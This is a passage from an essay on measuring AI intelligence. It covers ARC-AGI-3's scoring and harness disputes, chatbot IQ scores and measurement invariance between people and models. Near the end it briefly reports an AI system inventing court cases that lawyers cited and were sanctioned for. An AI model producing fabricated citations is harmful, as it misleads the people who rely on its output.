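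New combinations also vary in how new they are. DeepMind's network for Raven-style matrices did much better with new pairs of familiar relations than with relations it had never practiced. ARC has no comparable scale, because Chollet never found a way to quantify how much its hidden tasks differ from the public ones. A score of 91.25 percent on private tasks is strong evidence that a program can find new rules on colored grids. How well the same program would handle unfamiliar kinds of rules is unknown, and enough synthetic practice leaves fewer kinds of grid rules unfamiliar.

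Chollet and colleagues accept part of the defense. They write that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" and can adapt to tasks somewhat different from what they know. But they think this ability depends on knowing the general subject in a way that human reasoning does not. More puzzles in the same format could not settle this, because the format had become familiar, so for ARC-AGI-3 they replaced the grid pairs with interactive games.

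## ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on March 25, 2026, is a set of 135 simple video games that come with no words, rules or stated goal. Players have to discover how each game works, and what counts as winning, by playing it. Even Raven's matrices need more instruction than this, because someone has to show the test-taker that one of the pictures completes the design.

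The best AI model scored 0.5 percent at launch, and by December one had scored 100 percent. Some of that rise came from better models, and some from a change in how ARC Prize gave them the test.

### Working out the rules and the goal

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors, and takes one action. Depending on the game, the possible actions can include pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move and selecting a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The order of Raven's items similarly trained people without verbal instructions.

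In the ARC grid puzzles, test-takers had all the evidence in front of them and knew they had to produce a grid. In ARC-AGI-3, they also have to decide what to try and guess the goal. In the public game ls20, for example, the player moves through a maze. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) explains that stepping on a switch changes an icon on the other side of the screen. A player who watches only the area around the switch will conclude that it does nothing, and even a player who notices the icon still has to work out why it matters.

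The designers again allowed only Core Knowledge priors, but added simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They banned learned symbols, including conventions such as green for "go". One reason for leaving out words, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, is that a test in English would put any AI system that hadn't trained on a lot of text at a disadvantage. The designers also kept the games' names secret, since a name could hint at the goal.

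The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Except on tutorial levels, a player pressing random keys should win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, so that luck doesn't help much. On the first level of the game ls20, such a player wins once in 355 attempts.

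The ARC-AGI-3 games still use some learned conventions, so the claim in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that they "isolate abstract reasoning" is too strong. The prompt tells models that they are playing a game and should try to win. The game ls20 gives the player three lives, and r11l displays a move counter. Someone who has never played video games might not recognize these features. This has little effect on a comparison between models and the people ARC Prize tested in San Francisco, because both are familiar with video games, the models through large amounts of training text.

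### How people did

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, whom it didn't select for any particular skill. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people played each game, with one attempt each. As with ARC-AGI-2, a game qualified only if at least two people solved it, in this case by finishing every level.

ARC Prize calls the games 100 percent solvable by humans, but most attempts at the 25 public games failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at these games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42 percent). All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The public games are easier than the rest.

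ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level, leaving out those who didn't. It originally used the second-best player's count, but found that a single lucky choice could make the baseline very hard to match.

A score of 100 percent therefore means finishing every level about as efficiently as the typical person who completed that level, whereas an IQ of 100 is the average of everyone in the norm sample. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. In *momom2's Shortform*, the pseudonymous critic momom2 accused ARC Prize of choosing a measure that guarantees high human scores and punishes anything below them. The objection is fair when applied to the headline comparison of 100 percent for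 humans and less than 1 percent for models, but the gap at launch would still have been very large if ARC Prize had compared the models with the average tester.

### Scoring one level

The score for a level compares the human baseline, h, with the number of actions the model took, a:

Level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115 percent

Suppose that the baseline for the third level of a game is 20 actions and a model takes 25. Its score for the level is (20/25)², or 64 percent. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with six levels the third has a weight of 3 out of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. The model's result on that level therefore adds 0.64 × 3/21, or about 9 percentage points, to its score for the game. A model that gets stuck on the fourth level can't score more than 6/21, or 29 percent, for the game. The overall score is the average across games.

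Because of the squaring, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. A model can therefore complete some levels and still have a total near zero. ARC Prize wanted to penalize brute force and had reason to, since the two best entries in a 2025 preview competition had explored widely to try to reach a winning combination by chance.

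To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level. By then the level is worth only 4 percent, so ARC Prize considers the loss negligible. However, the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on one level presumably cannot play the later ones, which are worth more. This would hurt a model that learned slowly at first and then played well.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model loses no points however long it reasons before each move. In terms of Chollet's definition of intelligence, the score measures how much experience of a game the model needed, but not how much prior knowledge or computing it used.

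### Scores from March to December

Like ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 has a semi-private set and a private set, of 55 games each. ARC Prize does not accept results on the 25 public games as official scores, because developers can prepare for those games. The table shows scores on the semi-private games. Faisal, the source of the December figures, doesn't name the set, but ARC Prize's official scores for commercial models come from the semi-private one.

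| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | probably 97.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7 percent is from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that omits the harness each model used. It is probably a Provider Adapter score, because the same list includes Gemini 4 Argon's adapter score rather than its standard one.

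After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that the site's own coverage had made the same faulty comparison. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in about two months, is still remarkable.

Even the standard harness changed during the year. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, in which ARC Prize announced a score of 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, also linked to a new prompt that explicitly invited models to write notes for later turns. The original prompt had told them only that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. A psychologist who changed an IQ test's instructions in this way would need to check whether the old norms still applied. The new prompt may have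 helped later models somewhat, but it can't explain differences between models that all received it.

Not every model improved. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be good at finding rules in grids without being able to explore a game and remember what it has learned.

Small open models also improved in the competition, where programs run offline on limited hardware. Banwait reports that an early round was won with a score of 1.21 percent. Banwait's own system reached 16.53 percent, and Faisal reports that the Tufa Labs team won in December with 72.56 percent. These programs were built for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores partly reflect their designers' understanding of the games.

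### What the harness lets a model remember

The manual for a human test specifies what the examiner says, how much time people have and whether they can use paper. If every examiner follows it, differences in scores come from the people taking the test. A harness standardizes a machine's test in the same way, but it also controls what the test-taker remembers from one move to the next, which no human examiner can do.

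OpenAI examined this after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The model reasoned privately before each move, but the standard harness discarded that reasoning afterward. On the next turn the model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the harness could drop a model's first moves before the model finished that level.

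OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products:

- Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the record, so that it can build on earlier ideas.
- Compaction summarizes the record when it gets too long, instead of deleting the oldest part.

With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that a benchmark never measures a model alone, and that a fair test should use the settings developers train with and customers use. Its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own tests later supported it, although OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and ran its test itself, on public games.

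ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, replied that it gave every model the same settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an outdated interface to access OpenAI's models. The technical report had already defended a plain harness on the grounds that future systems with general intelligence won't need outside help tailored to each task. But retained reasoning and compaction are useful in any long task, not just in ARC-AGI-3.

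By September ARC Prize was testing models both ways. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the standard harness as one that carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, using the provider's own features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

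| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra did better without extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. Without extra reasoning, there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably came from compaction and the fuller record of the game. The highest-scoring adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

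In ARC Prize's view, the standard harness measures how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, including how well each one decides what to write down, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the memory its provider designed for it. The choice of harness affects the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but probably not with the adapters.

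The adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people. ARC Prize stresses that people and models received the same information about the games, but the standard harness gives models a notepad, which the human testers lacked, and takes away the memory of their own thoughts between moves, which the testers had. Writing good notes could be part of the ability being tested or a side task, and much the same question arose about counting in the shuffled alphabets. ARC Prize believes that a system with general intelligence should manage with either the adapter or the standard harness.

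### Harnesses written for the games

Neither of these harnesses contains advice about the games. Others do, and ARC Prize keeps them off its official leaderboard. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. It also tested a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using a few of the public games. That harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0 with or without it.

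More general designs can do well too. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use it to plan. Unmodified Claude models from mid-2026 scored about 99 percent on the public games this way. The result shows that the models could already do much of what the games required when their software organized the work. But when a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a second model and kept the better result, whereas people had only one attempt. ARC Prize has not released the other 110 games, so research such as *Schema* (2026), on the same harness, can use only the public ones.

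A harness also determines what a model sees. The human testers looked at a colored screen, but the official harness gave models each frame as numbers in text. Banwait tried both formats with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20. The model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when given the numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when given a picture. People needed about 10. This was a single trial, so it only illustrates the problem. ARC Prize had concluded that the text format wasn't holding models back, because the Duke harness succeeded on tr87 with the same format. That shows success was possible with text, but the format may still have made the games harder, even if it evidently no longer stops the strongest models.

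### Fewer actions than people

GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because an AI system would probably need to explore much more than a person even in games it could finish. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has inferred a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

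GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people did, which is what the test was designed to measure, but it used far more of other resources. These figures therefore don't mean that it learned with less effort. Its best run cost about $340 per game, but ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The model also had every opportunity to think before acting, whereas trying a key was often quicker for the human testers than thinking about it. They earned their bonuses for finishing games, not for using few actions, and ARC Prize asked them to stop after about 20 minutes.

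It may also have started with more relevant knowledge. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style, as NVARC did with grid puzzles, and the model would then need fewer actions on new ones. ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones to reduce this advantage but, as with the grid puzzles, nobody has published a measure of how different they are.

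The models' notes offer some evidence of learning during play. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and solved five that no model had solved before. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". These notes look more like a working model of the game than a memorized solution. However, the examples that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra come from public games, which the model might have seen in training. Its score on the semi-private games is stronger evidence, because ARC Prize has never published those games.

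### After ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, meaning scores have almost no room left to rise. ARC Prize agrees that the model has saturated the test, but does not consider it to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which by its definition means being able to learn everything that people can learn, and just as efficiently. When ARC Prize launched the test, it had said that saturating it would not prove AGI.

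When ARC Prize released its human data, though, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It treats the models' failure as evidence that they lack general intelligence, but does not treat their success as evidence that they have it. The two positions are compatible if learning simple games is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. In that case, a low score is more informative than a high one, and such a test is most useful while models are failing it.

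As ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have a narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a fixed goal that its designer chose. So a player never has to deal with chance or decide which of several goals is worth pursuing. Success on 55 such games is strong evidence that a player can learn rules by experiment in small, predictable worlds.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and aim it at the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. Choosing a new target because machines still fail at it raises the CAPTCHA objection again. Invention is also further from what Raven and Cattell were trying to measure. It is harder to score, because a new idea has no clear endpoint like winning an ARC-AGI-3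 game, where anyone can count the moves. Testing ten members of the public for 20 minutes each would also give a weak human baseline for invention.

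## IQ scores for chatbots and the test of measurement invariance

An ARC-AGI score is based on puzzles solved or levels completed. Other testers give AI models tests written for people and report the results as IQs. This takes little effort, because a test with human norms converts any number of right answers into an IQ, even when a model gave them. It is much harder to show that an IQ of 136 means the same thing for a model as for a person.

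### Tracking AI

Many headlines about chatbots' IQs go back to Tracking AI, Maxim Lott's website. Lott began with Mensa Norway's public test of 35 figure puzzles similar to Raven's. *AIs ranked by IQ*, Lott's account of the first round in March 2024, explains that the models got each puzzle in words, "as if one were giving the test to a blind person". One model averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85, the lowest score the test reports. Each question was worth 3 points at that end of the scale, so Lott estimated lower scores by subtracting 3 points for each further wrong answer. By this rule, a program that got everything wrong would have an IQ of 46.

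OpenAI's o1 later got 25 of the 35 questions right, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Because the puzzles were public and models might have seen them in training, Lott wrote a second set and kept it offline. The table combines scores from two CryptoSlate articles, *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* and *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*, and from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

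| Reported | Model | Public test | Offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | – | 136 |
| July 2026 | Claude 5 Fable | – | 130 |

o3's two IQs were 20 points apart. The highest public and offline scores belong to different models, so subtracting 136 from 150 doesn't give the gap for either of them. However, ETtoday reports that no model had scored above 130 offline before GPT-5.6. If GPT-5.4 Pro took the offline test, its score must have been at least 20 points below its public one.

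Exposure to the public puzzles could explain such a gap, but the offline test could also be harder, as CryptoSlate describes it. Norming corrects for a difference in difficulty only if comparable samples of people took both tests.

The best models may also be close to the maximum score on the public test. If each question is worth 3 points all the way up the scale, 35 right answers give an IQ of 151, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 would be almost a perfect score. Putting the puzzles into words solves part of them for the model, as with the digit matrices, though this may matter less now, since the versions of GPT-5.6 that took the offline test as images also scored 136.

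*GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, concludes that GPT-5.6 is cleverer than 99 percent of people. An IQ of 136 is higher than about 99 percent of scores in a human norm sample. Jaš (2025) similarly placed Tracking AI's scores on a human bell curve and found that recent models were often in the top tenth. Calling a model cleverer than people, rather than saying that it scored higher on a set of puzzles, attributes to it whatever the test measures in people.

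Some scores on the human scale don't come from a human test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes a site, AI IQ, that also gives models an "EQ", for emotional intelligence. The site converts two ratings from AI benchmarks to a human-style scale and averages them. Claude, an Anthropic model, is the judge for one of the benchmarks, so the site applies a 200-point penalty to offset possible favoritism. Claude Opus 4.7 led with an EQ of about 132, a figure that depends on the site's choice of conversion and penalty.

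### Parts of an adult Wechsler test

Clinical psychologists use longer tests that cover several abilities. The most widely used, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, combines its subtests into four indexes: verbal comprehension, working memory, perceptual reasoning and processing speed. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes an early informal trial in which ChatGPT got the maximum score on subtests of general knowledge and similarities between pairs of words.

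In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave ten models parts of the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. They turned the items into prompts, kept most of the manual's instructions, and had trained clinical psychologists score the answers. Some instructions did not suit chatbots. When the prompt included "Listen", one model replied only that it was listening.

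The researchers couldn't calculate a full IQ, because they had no faithful way to give the processing-speed subtests. These require the test-taker to do things like copy symbols quickly by hand. They could calculate the other indexes, which use the ordinary IQ scale. Subtests have a human mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. These are the results for three of the models:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
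|---|---|---|---|
| **Verbal comprehension index** | 141 | 141 | 145 |
| **Working memory index** | 150 | 145 | 145 |
| **Perceptual reasoning index** | 58 | 50 | 81 |
| Matrix Reasoning subtest | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Figure Weights subtest | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Picture Completion subtest | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4o's verbal score is 83 points, or 5.5 standard deviations, above its perceptual score. Hebb's patient with the damaged temporal lobe had a gap in the same direction, but a much smaller one. These models date from 2024, and newer ones read images far better. The low perceptual scores are therefore out of date, but the problems with interpreting the scores remain.

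The choice of norms is arbitrary. Wechsler scores depend on the test-taker's age, and the researchers used the norms for people aged 25 to 29. A model has no age, so these norms suit it no better than the norms for people aged 70, which could give it a different score for the same answers.

The same item can also require different things of a person and a model. In the Digit Span subtest, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it from memory. This tests working memory in people because the digits are gone when they answer. A model still has the digits in its prompt while it writes the answer, so it can copy them. The researchers acknowledge that access to the full text gave models an advantage on some subtests.

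### The charge of an ontological error

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build a general argument from these problems. They imagine strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it had died. They think an IQ or personality score for a language model may be equally meaningless. They call it an "ontological error" to treat such a score as a measurement of the human trait without first checking that the test works for models.

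They argue that a test can fail to transfer in two ways. In population mismatch, the test's designers chose and calibrated the items using a group that the new test-taker doesn't belong to, so the relation between answers and trait may be different even if the new test-taker has the trait. In construct mismatch, the trait itself may not carry over. Psychologists developed their constructs by observing people, who have bodies and live among other people, and quite different constructs may be useful for describing how models differ.

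The heart-rate analogy works better for personality than for reasoning. A robot arm has no pulse, but a model that solves new matrix puzzles is doing at least part of what the test was designed to elicit. Sühr and colleagues also accept that nobody can prove that models lack a trait such as personality. Researchers can, however, test whether the trait relates to answers in the same way in models and humans.

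### Measurement invariance

The simplest version of this relation is a straight line. For a given item, Sühr and colleagues write

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on the item, and ξ (xi) is the test-taker's level of the construct. The intercept α is the average score of test-takers for whom ξ is zero. The loading λ is how much the score rises when ξ rises by one unit, and ε is everything else that affects the score, such as luck. An item with a loading of zero does not measure the construct, however many people get it right.

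Measurement invariance requires the distribution of scores at each level of ξ to be the same in every group:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), for every score, every level y and every group g

F is the distribution of X, and the vertical bar means "given". So once someone knows a test-taker's level of the construct, learning whether the test-taker is a person or a model should not change their prediction of the score.

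The numbers in this example are invented. A test has three items, each worth up to 10 points. ξ is abstract reasoning, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among people. The table leaves out errors because they average to zero.

| Item | People in general | A person with ξ = 1 | Models in general | A model with ξ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 5 + 2ξ | 7 | 8 + 0.5ξ | 8 |
| Number series | 5 + 2ξ | 7 | 7 + 0.5ξ | 7 |
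| Figure analogy | 5 + 2ξ | 7 | 6 + 0ξ | 6 |
| **Total** | **15 + 6ξ** | **21** | **21 + ξ** | **21** |

The person and the model both score 21. A tester who has only human norms will solve 15 + 6ξ = 21 and conclude that both are one standard deviation above the human average, with an IQ of 115. This is right for the person but wrong for the model, whose ξ is 0 and whose IQ should be 100. Invariance fails because test takers with a ξ of 0 average 15 points if they are people and 21 if they are models.

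The low loadings also distort comparisons between models. A model with a ξ of 3 would score 24, which the human formula converts to a ξ of 1.5. The tester would conclude that the two models are half a unit apart in ability, when they are actually three units apart.

Comparing the groups' average ability requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. If the total for models were 21 + 6ξ, an extra point would reflect the same difference in ability in both groups, but every model would still score 6 points more than a person of equal ability.

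Training on similar puzzles could give real models a high intercept, because it can add points at any level of reasoning ability. The example still favors the human test, because it assumes that models have the same kind of abstract reasoning as people and differ only in how that reasoning affects their scores.

### Evidence from questionnaires

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the failure with real data from a personality questionnaire, not an IQ test. One item on the questionnaire, which measures the "Big Five" traits, reads: "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Agreement is supposed to indicate open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item loaded 0.60 on that trait. In 100 runs of GPT-4, it loaded 0.25, hardly more than its loading of 0.24 on neuroticism. With standardized scores, the squared loading is the share of variance that the trait explains, so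 open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variance in people's answers and about 6 percent in GPT-4's.

This shows how to do the calculation, but it is weak evidence even about personality. The human figure measures differences between 470 people, while GPT-4's measures differences between repeated answers from one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the variation would come from mood and carelessness, and there is no reason to expect it to follow the pattern found between people. GPT-4's answers to 18 items never varied, so the researchers had to leave those items out. They concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, and report that other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to answer as different characters, did not produce invariance either.

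*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result from a questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon. Answers from four older models generally met the usual criteria for validity, although LLaMA-2 fell short on one. To get varied answers from each model, the researchers picked a random question, gave it a random answer, and had the model continue from there with its earlier answers in view. This method may have contributed to the result, because a model that keeps its answers consistent with the preceding text will give related answers to related questions, even if it has nothing like an attitude to shopping.

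A direct test of what scores predict gave less favorable results. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated with one another much as psychological theory predicts, but they did not match what the models did in practical tasks such as writing reference letters for men and women. Some correlations with behavior were negative, so models that gave less sexist answers tended to write more sexist letters.

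These findings apply only partly to IQ tests, because an ability test observes some of the behavior it is meant to measure. A model can claim to be fair-minded without acting that way, but it can't solve a new matrix puzzle by claiming to be good at puzzles. It is still unclear how far a model's results on such puzzles generalize to other tasks.

### What a study of a matrix test would need

To check invariance for a matrix test, researchers would estimate each item's intercept and loading separately for people and for models, then compare them. Since matrix answers are either right or wrong, researchers would model the probability of a right answer with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The intercept then measures how easy the item is, and the loading measures how sharply it separates stronger test takers from weaker ones.

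The hardest part of a measurement invariance study would be defining the population of models, which norms would also require. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from very few originals. A sample of them would be like a human norm sample drawn from a handful of large families. Tracking AI's results have the same problem, since several of the top offline scores belong to versions of GPT-5.6. If the study needed 470 test takers, as in the personality example, there would be far too few independently trained leading models.

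Researchers would also have to decide what counts as one test-taker. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, so a model and its harness together may be the better unit. Repeated runs of one model would provide plenty of data, but only on how its answers vary from run to run, not on how models differ in ability.

The items would have to be new to both groups, appear in the same form for both, and cover a suitable range of difficulty. If every model solves a puzzle, or none does, the scores don't vary and its loading can't be estimated. GPT-4's 18 constant answers were useless for the same reason. Human tests are becoming too easy for the leading models, so the study would need harder puzzles, weaker models, or both.

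The researchers could then match people and models by total score and compare their results on each item. If the test is invariant, the same items should be hard for people and models with the same total. In earlier letter-string tests, GPT-4o nearly matched adults on analogies in the Latin alphabet but did much worse than they did when symbols replaced the letters. That was not a formal invariance study, and GPT-4o is an old model, but such a large difference in which items are hard would be evidence against invariance.

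Invariance is hard to achieve even among people, as Fox and Mitchum found when they compared two generations on Raven's matrices. The factor analyses of language models that Jung and colleagues review concern personality and values, and the patterns in them did not match those in people. Jung and colleagues left factor analysis out of their own study because it is unclear how to construct a sample of models. Other studies have applied factor analysis to ability scores across many models, but finding a common factor among models doesn't show that it is the same factor as in people.

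A test may not even be invariant between models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer who trains a model further on law can raise its average score considerably, but nobody would say this had raised its general intelligence. Further training on matrix puzzles could distort a ranking of models by IQ in the same way.

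### Which uses of the scores survive

One reply to this argument is that a score can describe performance without measuring an underlying trait. *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, a LessWrong post, proposes rating an AI system by how rare it is for a person to match its performance. About 7,000 students a year qualify for AIME, a mathematics competition, out of a US birth cohort of about 4.1 million, or roughly 1 in 600. The post converts this rarity to a "Math-IQ" of 144. According to the post, o1 reached this level in 2024.

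Counting how many people match a result requires no theory of intelligence, and the argument about invariance doesn't apply to it. Converting that count to an IQ is harder to defend. Most of the 4.1 million never try to qualify for AIME, so the rarity reflects interest and schooling as well as ability. A reader who sees "IQ 144" will also assume that the system has whatever else goes with that IQ in people. Reporting "25 of 35 puzzles right" avoids that assumption, and a tester can add a human percentile if the people in the norm sample took the test under similar conditions.

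Another reply is that comparisons with people are informative even without invariance. Sühr and colleagues largely agree, writing that such comparisons can offer valuable insights into models' abilities, and they value benchmarks for ranking models. For instance, the Wechsler results correctly showed in 2024 that models were much worse at picture puzzles than at verbal questions.

This reply holds for the task that people and models both did, but it doesn't justify predictions about other tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got an average human score on Figure Weights, which asks test-takers to balance scales with colored shapes. It scored in the lowest 0.1 percent on Picture Completion, which asks them to say what is missing from a picture. Both subtests belong to the same index because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. A psychologist who knew only the first result and treated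 Claude like a person would have greatly overestimated the second.

Such predictions can matter in practice. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, which in a person is good evidence of the ability to handle legal sources. Sühr and colleagues discuss this result alongside a case in which a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. People who pass the exam rarely invent precedents, but a model might, and no one could tell this from its score. The example doesn't show that the score itself was wrong.

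The last reply is that human tests can provide a first draft of the list of abilities to test in AI systems. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the broad abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a checklist of what AI systems should be able to do, and compares GPT-4 with GPT-5 on them. A list that psychologists built over a century is less likely to miss an important ability than one that AI researchers draw up from scratch, and using it doesn't require models' abilities to be related to each other in the way people's are.

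Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, went further and rewrote the draft. They found the Wechsler test too easy for models in some areas and too hard in others, so they built the AIQ Benchmark, with 428 new items in nine subtests. Digit strings in the Wechsler test stop at nine digits, while those in the new one run to 1,600. The scores of two Gemini models, released about two years apart, show how quickly results change:

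| Percent correct | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra with balanced scales, in words | 46.2 | 97.4 |
| Algebra with balanced scales, in pictures | 30.8 | 97.4 |
| Completing patterns, including matrices | 28.9 | 80.0 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 79.6 |
| Putting long strings of numbers in order | 61.1 | 100.0 |

Without human norms, the researchers compare each model with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They estimate that Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering an item correctly are 52 times as high. If Gemini 1.5 Flash has an even chance of getting an item right, Gemini 3.1 Pro would get it right about 98 percent of the time. This comparison clearly describes performance on these items, but an "AIQ" is not a quotient or a rank in the sense that an IQ is, because one reference model is not a population.

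The researchers also conclude that models have an architectural bias toward language, because scores improved sooner on algebra items in words than on those in pictures. But in their own data, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same on both, which weakens this conclusion. The early gap may just reflect what developers worked on first.

Their paper warns against assuming that abilities have the same structure in brains and models, but its subtests keep the names used in human tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every item correctly in the four called working memory tests. In each, the string stays in the prompt while the model picks the option that copies, reverses or sorts it. "Copying" and "sorting" would be safer names for these subtests until someone shows that the scores predict how well a model remembers things in other tasks.

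## Whether abstraction puzzles stand in for general intelligence in machines

A short matrix test can stand in for a much longer set of tests in humans because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The same shortcut works for AI models only if models that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others, and if their scores on abstraction puzzles follow that pattern.

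### The general factor in AI models

Researchers look for a general factor by treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark (a standard AI test) as a subtest. They report the share of score variation the factor explains, which is the average of the squared loadings. If three tests had loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the factor would explain (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) / 3, or about 65 percent.

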